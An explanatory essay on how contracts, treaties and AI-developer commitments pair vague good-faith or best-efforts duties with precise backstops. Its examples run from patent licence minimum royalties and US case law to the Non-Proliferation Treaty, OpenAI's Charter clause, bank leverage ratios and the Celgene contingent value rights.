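# Precise backstops behind good-faith obligations: how they are designed in contracts, treaties and AI governance

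## What a precise backstop behind a good-faith duty is

Contracts, treaties and public pledges often contain promises about conduct, such as to negotiate in good faith or to use best efforts. A promise of this kind is a good-faith duty, and exactly what it requires stays open until someone judges the conduct afterwards. A backstop is a precise commitment that the parties add in case the duty fails. Patent lawyers have drafted backstops since at least the 1930s, and a patent licence is the easiest place to see how one works.

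Suppose an inventor gives a manufacturer the exclusive right to make and sell a new lamp, and the manufacturer promises its best efforts to sell it. The manufacturer also agrees to a minimum royalty of $50,000 a year. If the inventor receives less, the licence becomes non-exclusive, so the manufacturer may still sell lamps but the inventor may license its competitors too. This backstop has four parts. The trigger is the checkable fact that brings it into effect, in this case a year's royalties below $50,000. The consequence is the loss of exclusivity. The decider is whoever determines that the royalties fell short, in practice the inventor reading a royalty statement, or a court if the manufacturer disputes the figures. The fourth part, protection against later change, is whatever keeps the backstop in force when one side wants it to lapse.

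The inventor cares about the manufacturer's effort, which the parties cannot measure directly, so the trigger in this licence uses a proxy they can measure, royalties. Royalties also depend on whether the year is good or bad, so a lazy manufacturer can reach $50,000 and a diligent one can miss it.

One example is a licence for ultraviolet burners that a group of German inventors granted to an American company, Hanovia, with effect from January 1936. The clause is recorded in *Kennedy v. Engelhard Industries, Inc* (1961), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Hanovia's licence was exclusive as long as its royalties reached $1,000 in the first year, $1,250 in the second, and $1,750, later $2,000, after that. If royalties fell short, the inventors could make the licence non-exclusive on ninety days' notice, but Hanovia could keep its exclusivity by paying the difference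 within that period.

The clause did not protect a licensor who neglected to send the notice. The US government took over the inventors' rights in 1943, Hanovia stopped paying after September 1949, and as far as the court could tell, nobody sent the notice. When the government sued Hanovia's successor for failing to promote the burners, the judges thought it unjust for such a duty to arise from a notice that the licensor had neglected to send. A sample clause in Law Insider, an online library of contract language, addresses this problem by letting a licensor who gives no notice in one year still enforce the minimum in any later year.

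### The terms

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) gives the statutory definition of good faith in American commercial law as honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. This definition leaves a lot open. The cable company Cox settled a dispute with a contract that anticipated a later agreement with the network operator T-Mobile but left important terms of that agreement blank. A lower court barred Cox from partnering with any other operator until it had signed with T-Mobile. The Supreme Court of Delaware (2022) lifted the ban because the settlement required the two companies only to negotiate the missing terms in good faith.

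An organisation that depends on such a promise for its funding can find it too weak. ITSO is the intergovernmental body that oversees the public-service obligations of the satellite operator Intelsat. Under an agreement, its director general and Intelsat's chief executive negotiate ITSO's funding in good faith. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) lists this wording as the organisation's main weakness.

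A best-efforts clause requires more than good faith. Contreras (2022), in *Exclusive Licenses*, explains that good faith is mainly about honesty and fairness, while an efforts clause concerns how hard a party tries. Many transactional lawyers rank "best efforts" above "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable" efforts, and believe that it can oblige a company to risk ruin. Contreras finds little support for this in the cases, which generally let a licensee make reasoned business decisions. Adams Drafting's *A New Taxonomy of Vagueness in Contracts* (2016), a blog post whose proposed classification its author later withdrew, says more flatly that US courts read every efforts standard as reasonable efforts.

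The Second Circuit's *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979) shows what a promise of best efforts can require. Falstaff, a brewer, bought the Ballantine beer brands in 1972 for $4 million plus fifty cents a barrel for six years, and promised best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales". An investor who took control of Falstaff in 1975 cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed the depot that served small shops and bars around New York. Ballantine's sales fell 63% between 1974 and 1977. The court held that Falstaff had to look for steps that might slow the decline without substantial losses, though it did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine. The seller won by showing that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume".

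Scott and Triantis illustrate the difference between a rule and a standard with a contract for a widget. A requirement that the widget weigh ten pounds is a rule, because the parties fixed its content in advance, while a requirement that it be of merchantable quality is a standard. If the buyer sues under the standard, the two sides will argue for different proxies for quality, including weight, and the court will choose among them.

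A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider at acceptable cost. The inventor may know that the manufacturer's sales staff ignore her lamp, but to prove it she would need their testimony, the company's internal records and probably an expert on the lamp trade. She can prove a shortfall in royalties with a bank statement. Some economists concluded that parties would therefore contract on something like sales volume instead of effort. Scott and Triantis object that "best efforts" clauses are common, and that a court can find workable evidence for a vague term, though doing so is costly. The Falstaff litigation supports their view. The trial judge estimated the lost royalties by assuming that Ballantine's sales would otherwise have declined only as fast as those of two rival beers, Rheingold and Schaefer. The appeals court upheld the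 figure while admitting that it might overcompensate the seller.

### Clauses that look like backstops

A minimum royalty can serve several purposes in a licence, and only one of them is to act as a backstop. If the minimum is a true backstop, a manufacturer that pays the $50,000 but makes no effort to sell the lamp has broken its promise of best efforts, even though the trigger was never met. A manufacturer that works hard to sell the lamp but falls short of the minimum loses exclusivity, even though it has kept that promise.

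Falstaff was in the position of the first manufacturer. Besides promising best efforts, it had agreed to pay $1.1 million for each remaining year of the royalty period if it "substantially" discontinued distribution of Ballantine beer. The seller claimed this sum as well as damages, and one can see why: the 518,899 barrels that Falstaff sold in 1977 earned a royalty of only about $259,000. The Second Circuit refused, since half a million barrels was still a real quantity of beer. But it upheld the damages for breach of best efforts. The fixed payment had neither defined the duty nor limited what the seller could recover for its breach. (The trigger was also a poor one. Nobody should need an appeal to find out whether a precise commitment has come into effect.)

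A definition of the duty works differently, because it settles what counts as performance. Under section 1-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American commercial law, parties may not disclaim the Code's duties of good faith, diligence, reasonableness and care. They may agree on the standards that measure those duties, provided the standards are not "manifestly unreasonable" (New York State Senate, *Variation by Agreement*, 2014). Contreras reprints a non-numerical definition from a pharmaceutical licence, which measured the licensee's efforts against those of similar-sized companies for their own products of similar market potential. That leaves less to dispute, though a court would still have to judge what similar companies do. If the parties instead define best efforts as a number, a manufacturer that reaches it has performed even if it shelved the lamp, while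 one that tried and fell short is in breach.

Under a safe harbour, reaching the number counts as compliance, but missing it does not prove a breach, so a hard-working manufacturer that falls short can still defend its efforts in court. The danger is fixing the number before anyone knows what conduct is adequate. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, the Institute for Law & AI's response to a California working group on advanced AI models, raised this objection to safe harbours that would limit developers' liability for harm. It called them "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust mitigations.

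A cap on liability leaves the duty in place but limits the remedy. In *McEvoy Co. v. Kelley*, the court read a minimum royalty as a condition for keeping the licence rather than a debt. The contract made termination the licensors' sole remedy, so if the licensee missed the minimum, they could take the licence back but could not collect the shortfall.

The last look-alike is a rule that replaces the duty, which licensors have created by accident. American courts often imply a duty of reasonable efforts when an exclusive licensee has promised none, because a licensor who relies on royalties would otherwise have no protection if the licensee did nothing. A large enough fixed payment removes that reason. In *Permanence Corporation v. Kennametal, Inc* (1990), a toolmaker had paid $250,000 for exclusive rights to a metalworking process, part of it as advance royalties. The Sixth Circuit treated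 the money as protection "in lieu of" an efforts clause and reasoned that Permanence should have written best efforts into the contract if it wanted them as well. *So You Received a Big Check* (2024) describes a similar result for a trademark licence covering video and television equipment, where the court found the minimum of $4 million a year substantial enough to make an implied duty unnecessary. The German inventors' clause had this effect too. Their licence contained no express promise of efforts, and the Third Circuit declined to imply one for licensors who could take back exclusivity whenever royalties fell short.

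When a contract sets a minimum but is silent on effort, it is hard to predict how a court will read the minimum. Contreras compares two cases. In *Havel v. Kelsey-Hayes*, the licensor's only right if he received less than $20,000 in a year was to terminate, and a New York court still found a duty of reasonable efforts, partly because nothing guaranteed the minimum. In *Bellows v. Squibb*, the licensor could terminate if he received less than $50,000 in a year, and an Illinois federal court found no duty. The Bellows contract did foresee that Squibb might choose not to exploit the invention, which partly explains the difference, but that is a thin distinction for a licence to rest on.

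### The sentence that decides

A drafter can avoid most of this uncertainty with a few words. Here is the lamp licence in five versions.

| Wording | Kind of clause | The manufacturer pays $50,000 and shelves the lamp | The manufacturer tries hard and falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Licensee shall use best efforts. Royalties shall in any event be no less than $50,000 a year, failing which the Licensor may, without limiting its other rights, make the licence non-exclusive." | Backstop | Breach of best efforts | No breach of best efforts; loses exclusivity |
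| "'Best efforts' means paying at least $50,000 a year in royalties." | Definition | No breach | Breach |
| "Royalties of $50,000 in a year count as best efforts for that year." | Safe harbour | No breach | A court judges the efforts |
| "The Licensor's sole remedy for any failure to sell is to make the licence non-exclusive if royalties fall below $50,000." | Cap on liability | Breach without a remedy | Loses exclusivity and nothing more |
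| "In lieu of any duty to promote the lamp, the Licensee shall pay $50,000 a year to remain exclusive." | Replacement | No duty to breach | Loses exclusivity; effort is irrelevant |

In the first version, "in any event no less than" makes the minimum independent of effort, so the manufacturer cannot use a bad market as an excuse for missing it. Those words leave open whether reaching the minimum is enough, and "without limiting" makes clear that it is not. The phrase matters because courts, following maxims of interpretation, tend to treat a list of specific items as complete if it stands alone. If the list is attached to a general phrase, they tend to confine the phrase to things of the same kind. Scott and Triantis cite a lease that allowed termination "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and damage to the premises. The tenant kept a dog, in violation of the lease, and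 the appeals court held that this was not good cause. Taco Bell's franchise agreement guards against such a reading by requiring the franchisee to use best efforts and, "without limiting the generality of the foregoing", to do a series of more specific things.

### The reverse arrangement

Some agreements use a vague term as the backstop to precise ones. Under a typical loan agreement, the lender can demand early repayment if the borrower misses an instalment or breaks a specific covenant, such as a promise to keep important assets insured. Many lenders also reserve the right to demand repayment if they believe in good faith that the prospect of payment is impaired. According to Scott and Triantis, the parties add this clause because listing every way a borrower might endanger the loan would be too expensive. The specific covenants still matter because a court will read the vague clause in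 light of them. The good-faith requirement restrains the lender, who might otherwise call in a sound loan to lend the money again at a higher rate.

A vague duty in this position discourages avoidance. Scott and Triantis imagine a seller who owes a ten-pound widget and finds it cheaper to buy a biased scale than to make the widget properly. If the seller can't know what evidence a court will choose, it has less reason to tamper with any one piece. The first version of the lamp licence also protects the inventor this way. She can still claim the minimum payment if effort is too expensive to prove, and she can rely on the promise of best efforts if the manufacturer pays the minimum out of other income and keeps the lamp off the market to protect its own product.

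The problem is acute in agreements about AI, because developers and governments are making promises about systems whose abilities nobody can specify in advance. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes OpenAI's promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" in arguing that companies need to put "actual muscle" behind their commitments. But precise terms can be hard to apply or turn out to be wrong. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI under an agreement of which several parts depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out how hard it would be to measure whether a system had reached it. A researcher at Forethought drafted a plain-English treaty for an international AGI project and warned that its specifics were "almost certainly off-base". A backstop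 needs to be precise only about a few facts that someone can check, and it leaves the rest of the promise as broad as the uncertainty requires.

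## Why the main duty stays vague and what a backstop adds

Instead of relying on a vague promise, the inventor and the manufacturer could list how many advertisements the manufacturer must buy and how many sales staff it must employ, in good years and in bad ones. Few licences go that far, because someone has to foresee each situation, work out what the manufacturer should do in it and get the other side to agree. "Best efforts" takes two words to write, and the expense comes later, if the parties end up in court. Scott and Triantis call the costs of drafting a contract front-end costs and the costs of enforcing it back-end costs. They argue that parties mix precise and vague terms to get the strongest incentives for what they spend on both.

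Parties pay to draft every clause, including those about situations that never arise, but they pay for litigation only if a situation does arise, and even then they may settle. For an unlikely event, it can be cheaper to write a vague term and risk an expensive trial.

A court can also use hindsight. Triantis (2002), in *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms*, gives the example of a publisher paying an author for an economics book. The contract could tie payment to two years' sales or the number of journal reviews, which are easy to prove, or to the book's contribution to knowledge, which is harder to prove. If it instead promises more for a book of "high quality", the court can weigh all three afterwards, when it can find out whether the book sold because it was good or because a professor required two thousand students to buy it.

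Scott and Triantis recommend precise terms when a proxy will stay accurate whatever happens, and vague terms when its accuracy depends on later events. The Falstaff case fits this advice because the parties would have had trouble naming the right rival beers for a comparison when they signed in 1972.

### A worked example

Some invented figures for the lamp licence can show what a backstop adds. In nine years out of ten, demand is ordinary, and a diligent manufacturer would earn the inventor $50,000 in royalties. In the tenth year, film studios take up the lamp, demand booms, and a diligent manufacturer would earn her $400,000. The manufacturer also sells its own lamp and would rather neglect hers. If it neglects hers, she earns $10,000 in an ordinary year and $50,000 in a boom. A lawsuit over best efforts would cost her $60,000 she can't recover, and she would win four times out of five.

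Suppose the licence contains only a rule that the manufacturer must pay at least $50,000 a year. The inventor gets her money in ordinary years. In a boom, the manufacturer reaches the minimum without trying and can ignore the film studios, which costs her $350,000.

Now suppose the licence contains only a promise of best efforts. Neglect in an ordinary year costs the inventor $40,000, but a lawsuit would cost her $60,000, so she won't sue and the manufacturer knows it. In a boom she could expect to recover $280,000, so her threat to sue is believable, and the manufacturer will serve the studios as long as that costs it less than losing the case.

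| Terms of the licence | Inventor's loss in an ordinary year | Inventor's loss in a boom | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum royalty alone | $0 | $350,000 | $35,000 |
| Best efforts alone | $40,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| Best efforts with the minimum as a backstop | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When a contract has both terms, the minimum covers losses too small to litigate, and the vague promise covers a loss that nobody foresaw. The zero in the last row leaves out the cost of negotiating the minimum and the effect of a slump. If even hard work would bring in only $20,000, the manufacturer owes another $30,000 through no fault of its own, and it will want a lower royalty rate or some other concession for taking that risk. The minimum also has to remain a backstop. If a court treats it as a replacement for the duty, as the Sixth Circuit did with Kennametal's advance royalties, the inventor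 is back in the first row without having agreed to it.

### Vagueness on purpose

The cost of drafting can't explain every vague clause. When one company agrees to buy another, the contract usually lets the buyer walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, point out that a numerical test, such as a set fall in revenue or share price, would be easy to write and cheap to prove. Commentators have urged lawyers to adopt such tests since at least the economic shock of September 2001. The clause is among the most heavily negotiated terms apart from price, yet it still typically contains no numbers.

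They argue that expensive litigation can be useful. Revenue can fall in a healthy company or hold up in a failing one, so a contract that depends on revenue alone automatically gives the wrong result in those cases. Under a vague clause, a seller who thinks the buyer had no right to walk away must pay for a long trial to prove it. She knows better than anyone whether her company is in trouble, and she will pay only if she expects to win.

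Suppose $10 million is at stake and the court reaches the right answer 80% of the time. Before costs, the owner of a sound company can expect $8 million from a lawsuit, and the owner of a troubled one $2 million. If the trial costs $3 million, only the owner of the sound company sues. Both would sue if it cost $1 million, and neither would if it cost $9 million. A buyer who knows this has little reason to abandon a sound company, so the trial may never take place. Choi and Triantis conclude that a more accurate court could make matters worse if it were also cheaper.

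This matters for designing a backstop because parties can change the stakes by fixing damages in advance. If the contract limited the seller to $3 million, even the owner of the sound company could expect to recover only $2.4 million from a trial costing $3 million, so she would let the buyer go. If a modest fixed payment is the only remedy, it can remove the threat of a lawsuit that backs the vague duty. Choi and Triantis claim only that a vague clause can do better than a numerical one, and they don't compare it with other ways of solving the same problem.

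That argument holds only if court judgments have some connection with the truth. *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* (Gennaioli and Ponzetto, 2017) models what happens when judges are biased and litigants hide evidence. A principal hires an agent, who chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1 at a personal cost *C(a)*. The service is worth *v* to the principal with probability *a*, and nothing otherwise. If the principal and agent could contract on effort directly, they would choose the level at which the cost of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, or *C′(a) = v*. Since they can't, the payment has to depend on proxies. Courts reliably recognise the proxies that earlier judgments used. A litigant can also propose a new one, but the other side may withhold the evidence and a biased judge may ignore it.

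Gennaioli and Ponzetto find that the best contract still lets the judge consider new proxies, even if the courts are very imperfect. New evidence can expose bad work that the established proxies missed, so the agent is less likely to be paid for it. But a biased judge may disregard evidence of good work. The parties can make up for this by raising the payment for success or, if the bias is extreme, by making the principal prove that the work was bad. In the model, both parties care only about average outcomes, so a higher payment would do little to help a small company that one wrong judgment would ruin.

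Each judgment also makes the next one easier to predict. After the Falstaff case, other courts compared distributors with similar companies, and drafters began to write such benchmarks into their contracts. But litigation can loosen a precise term. Construction contracts often let a builder claim more money if the ground differs from what the parties expected, provided the builder notifies the owner. Federal contracts in the United States call for written notice, but the courts came to accept a conversation as notice. If a drafter makes formal notice the trigger of a backstop, courts could accept informal notice there too.

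All of this requires a steady supply of lawsuits. American judges worked out what "best efforts" means through many cases involving distributors and franchisees. There are only a few nuclear powers and a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), and their vague promises may never reach a court.

### Do lawyers reason this way?

Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, objects that practising lawyers have barely heard of the trade-off between drafting and enforcement costs. He also thinks the theory gets negotiation wrong. Scott and Triantis assume the parties minimise their combined costs, but real negotiators withhold information and pursue their own interests. One side may want a vague term because it expects to do better in a dispute. Thomas adds that the parties could not calculate the trade-off, because they would have to predict,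 before signing, which disputes will arise, when, with what probability and at what cost.

This is hard to dispute as a description of practice, especially since the scholars who developed the theory have conceded much of it. Thomas quotes Triantis, who in 2013 was surprised at how little even prominent deal lawyers anticipate the later consequences of what they draft. He also cites a book in which Scott and Mitu Gulati proposed that the lawyers who answered a survey had "a different model of contracting" in mind. The material-adverse-change clause looks like a counterexample, since lawyers negotiate it hard and have kept it vague against advice. But Thomas also cites research that found obsolete terms in contracts drafted by private-equity lawyers. Habit could keep a vague clause in use too, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone chose it well.

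The lamp figures support Thomas's point that the choice between a rule and a standard can't rest on such a calculation. If a boom comes in 10 years out of 100, the minimum alone costs the inventor slightly less than best efforts alone. If it comes in 11, the minimum costs her more, $38,500 a year against $35,600 for best efforts. No negotiator could forecast demand that precisely. The case for using both holds whether booms are common or rare, and the inventor's threat to sue in a boom stays believable as long as her chance of winning is above about 17%. If anything, the uncertainty Thomas describes is a reason to add a backstop.

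His point about self-interest is a bigger problem. The manufacturer benefits from having only a best-efforts duty, because it can neglect the lamp in ordinary years without being sued. It will tell the inventor, correctly, that nobody can predict sales. But it also knows more about likely sales than she does, and can argue for a lower minimum. She may hesitate to insist because, as Triantis notes, a party who asks to replace trust with express terms can look as if they don't feel bound by trust. She will probably get a useful minimum only if she asks while she can still withhold something, such as the exclusive licence.

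### What a bare duty is worth

A party without a precise commitment may have nothing it can enforce. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business had agreed in principle to sell it for £2 million. They promised to stop dealing with anyone else if the buyers' bank confirmed that the money was available. The bank confirmed it, but the owners sold to someone else. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that English law does not enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith. Lord Ackner called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". He reasoned that each side may pursue its own interest and threaten to walk out, and that a court cannot police whether it had a proper reason to leave. The buyers kept £700 in damages for misrepresentation.

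The promise not to deal with others failed too, because it had no end date. Lord Ackner accepted that it could have bound the owners if it had covered a fixed period, and the following year the Court of Appeal enforced a two-week promise of this kind in *Pitt v PHH Asset Management*.

Courts in Delaware are more generous. In 2006 SIGA, a company with a promising smallpox drug and little money, was discussing a merger with PharmAthene, which lent it $3 million. They agreed that if the merger fell through, they would negotiate a licence for the drug in good faith, in accordance with an attached term sheet marked "non binding". By the time the merger fell through, the drug's prospects had improved, and SIGA demanded $100 million up front instead of the $6 million in the term sheet.

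PharmAthene sued, and in 2013 the Supreme Court of Delaware held that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith. It also held that PharmAthene could recover the profit it had expected from the licence, because the trial judge had found that the two companies would otherwise have reached a deal. The trial judge had at first considered those profits too speculative to award as a lump sum, but now set them at about $113 million before interest. The Supreme Court upheld the award in December 2015, nine years after the lawsuit began.

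The term sheet was not a backstop, because nothing in the contract brought it into effect if the talks failed. But it gave the judge a record of how far SIGA had moved and a basis for estimating what PharmAthene had lost. The settlement between Cox and T-Mobile left important terms blank, so a judge would find it much harder to estimate the loss from a breach. A backstop in SIGA's contract might have turned the term sheet into a binding licence after ninety days without agreement, or sent the open points to an arbitrator. SIGA might have agreed to such a clause because it needed the loan, and PharmAthene would then have had less need to spend nine years in court.

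### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known duty to negotiate in good faith is in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. The states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and every party undertook in Article VI "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, specifies no consequence for failure, and gives nobody the power to decide whether a state has complied.

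In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held unanimously that the duty requires states to bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. But this was an advisory opinion, which is not binding, and the judges set no deadline.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014 to enforce the duty. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three without deciding whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. The majority held that there was no dispute to decide because the Marshall Islands had not made its disagreement with those governments clear enough before it sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's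 casting vote decided it.

The parties have also tried to make the duty more precise at the conferences that review the treaty about every five years. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps. One was to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, with the aim of finishing within five years, but the five years passed without a ban. Another was to preserve the treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In 2010 the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions and called on the nuclear-weapon states to report their progress in 2014. Anyone could check whether states had taken some of these steps, but a state that missed one lost nothing. The states without nuclear weapons had also given up their strongest source of pressure in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely beyond its original 25-year term.

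The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have not agreed on a final document since 2010. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May in the third consecutive failure, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The chairman had weakened the text to seek consensus among the 191 parties. An early draft called directly on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that this call was gone by the last day.

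The chairman did not say who had blocked the agreement, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that a single regional issue also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. When a new step needs everyone's consent, a dispute about something else can block it. This is a strong reason to negotiate a backstop together with the duty, before any party has received its side of the bargain.

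Precise wording alone would not have been enough. The treaty's duty to admit international inspectors is much easier to check than Article VI, but AP reports that Iran has not let them into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building" artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

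The consequence is drastic and fairly clear, but the trigger is only a suggestion, and it is poorly chosen. Estimating a probability takes judgment, so two competent forecasters could disagree about the same laboratory, and much of the evidence would be inside the rival company. OpenAI could reject almost any candidate as not "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and since the Charter doesn't say who decides, OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had to stop. The plan to settle the details later has the same weakness as the review conferences. OpenAI would have to negotiate the terms of its own withdrawal while it was losing and its investors and employees had strong reasons to object.

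The clause has become less prominent without being formally withdrawn. In April 2026 the company's chief executive set out five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which mentions neither the clause nor the Charter. Altman does expect that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) noted that the promise to step aside was missing. In June OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work, but the Charter, including the clause, was still on its website.

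In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended competition in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they proposed shared industry standards with a series of capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Every company could keep competing until it reached a threshold it was not ready to cross, whereas the 2018 clause would have had the company that was behind stop competing and help the leader.

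## Choosing a trigger that can be checked

Altman and Brockman's proposal needs a way to tell whether a developer has reached a threshold. The developer would have to accept the result, and so would rivals and governments that don't trust the developer. The problem is much easier in the lamp licence, but its royalty clause is enough to illustrate five tests for a trigger.

1. Outsiders can verify it, as they can a shortfall in royalties.
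2. The promisor cannot easily manipulate it. A manufacturer just short of the minimum could bill January's orders in December, or buy a few hundred lamps itself.
3. It tracks the purpose of the duty. Royalties do so only loosely, because they also depend on demand.
4. It arrives in time to act on. If the inventor sees one statement a year, she may learn that her lamps aren't selling after the film studios have bought someone else's.
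5. The text fixes the measurement procedure. A licence that mentions only "royalties of $50,000" leaves open whether returned lamps count, and which year a late payment belongs to.

A trigger rarely does well on all five. The numbers that are easiest to check tend to be less closely related to what the parties care about, and the earliest warning is seldom the most accurate. A drafter has to decide which weakness would do the least harm.

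### A floor under bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested and the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators want banks with riskier assets to have more capital, so they multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight, perhaps 0% for a government bond and 100% for a loan to a company. They then require capital equal to a fixed share of the total. Regulators let many large banks estimate these risks with their own models, and lower risk estimates reduce the capital a bank needs.

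This requirement is far more detailed than a promise of best efforts, but it has a similar weakness, because it depends on judgments that the bank makes in its own favour. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators added a cruder limit to back it up. Under the Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements*, a bank divides its Tier 1 capital (mostly shares and retained profits) by its total exposure, including some commitments that aren't on its balance sheet. The result must be at least 3%. The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the risks. In its current rules, the Committee still calls the ratio a "backstop" that reinforces the risk-weighted requirements.

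A short calculation shows when the backstop takes over. The Basel Committee requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, and a further buffer of 2.5% brings the total to 8.5%. Let *E* be a bank's total exposure and *w* its average risk weight, so that its risk-weighted assets are *w × E*. The bank then needs capital of

- 8.5% × *w × E* under the risk-weighted requirement, and
- 3% × *E* under the leverage ratio.

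The leverage ratio requires more capital when 8.5% × *w* is less than 3%, which happens when *w* is below about 35%.

A bank with $100 billion of exposure and an average risk weight of 50% needs $4.25 billion of capital under the risk-weighted requirement and $3 billion under the leverage ratio, so the leverage ratio has no effect. If the bank then adopts a model that halves its average risk weight to 25%, its risk-weighted requirement falls to about $2.1 billion. The bank must still hold $3 billion under the leverage ratio, whether the new model measures risk more accurately or was designed to lower the requirement.

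American regulators set the ratio higher for their largest banks and later decided that they had gone too far. According to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), a 2014 rule required the biggest banking groups to keep a ratio above 5% if they wanted to pay dividends and bonuses freely. Their insured subsidiaries needed 6% to count as "well capitalized". Against the same 8.5%, those levels would take over at average risk weights below 59% and 71%. (The largest American banks also face higher risk-weighted requirements, so the true figures are lower.)

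The three agencies argued that a ratio this high was no longer a backstop. When the ratio is the binding limit, a subsidiary at the 6% level needs $6 of capital for every $100 of assets, whether they are government bonds or risky loans. Under risk weights of 0% and 100%, the bonds would need no capital and the loans $8.50. A bank limited by the ratio can therefore swap bonds for loans without raising capital, which the risk weights are meant to discourage. The agencies were especially concerned that large banks would trade less US government debt.

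Their new rule took effect on 1 April 2026. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025), it replaces the extra 2% for banking groups with half of a surcharge that regulators already calculate for each group. For subsidiaries, the extra amount can't exceed 1%, so their total leverage requirement is at most 4%. On the same simple assumptions, a 4% leverage requirement calls for more capital than the risk-based requirement when the average risk weight is below 47%.

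The Federal Reserve's board approved the rule by five votes to two, according to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. Governor Michael Barr (2025), who dissented, estimated in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* that it would cut required capital by $219 billion, or 28%, at the groups' bank subsidiaries, compared with 1.4% for the groups as a whole. Banks had been lowering the average risk weight of their assets, he wrote, and a weaker ratio would give them more reason to do so. He also doubted that the change would help the market for government debt, since most of that trading takes place in the groups' securities dealers, most of the cut was in their banks, and the spare capital could just as easily go to shareholders.

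Both sides say they want a backstop and disagree over the number. The agencies are right that a limit that binds most of the time becomes the main rule, and banks will then plan around a proxy that ignores risk. But Barr's point about where the trading takes place is hard to answer, and it weakens the main reason for such a deep cut at the subsidiaries. He also objected that the new formula makes a simple ratio harder for the market to understand, though that seems a smaller problem. The surcharge depends on things like a group's size, complexity and links to other firms, so a bank can't lower it by changing its estimates of how risky its loans are.

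Before setting a numerical trigger, the parties can run a similar check by working out how often it would have been met in recent years. If it would nearly always have been met, they are writing a new main duty rather than a backstop.

### The Celgene deadline

A clear trigger can still lead to years of litigation. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene in 2019, the companies tied part of the price to three experimental drugs. For each share, Celgene's shareholders received one Bristol-Myers share, $50 in cash and a contingent value right, a security that pays only if a specified event occurs.

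Bristol-Myers Squibb's *Contingent Value Rights Agreement* (2019) required a payment of $9 per right if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs by set deadlines. Ozanimod, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, and liso-cel, a cell therapy for lymphoma, had to be approved by 31 December 2020, and a second cell therapy, for multiple myeloma, by 31 March 2021. If any approval was a day late, the holders would get nothing.

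The FDA approved ozanimod on time. It found problems at two sites where Bristol-Myers planned to make liso-cel, and it approved that therapy 36 days after its deadline. Bristol-Myers announced that the agreement had terminated automatically. The termination saved the company about $6.4 billion, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA approved the third drug on 26 March 2021, five days before its deadline, but the agreement had already ended.

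This trigger does very well on some of the tests. FDA approvals are public, the agreement named the drug, the disease and the type of application, and nobody disputes that the approval was late. It is weaker at resisting manipulation. The FDA decided the outcome, but Bristol-Myers prepared the application and the factories, and it stood to gain $6.4 billion from a short delay. The drafters therefore protected the trigger with a vague duty. The company had to use "diligent efforts", defined as the efforts and resources it would normally devote, in its reasonable business discretion, to a product of similar market potential at a similar stage. The definition also listed relevant factors, including safety, competition and profitability.

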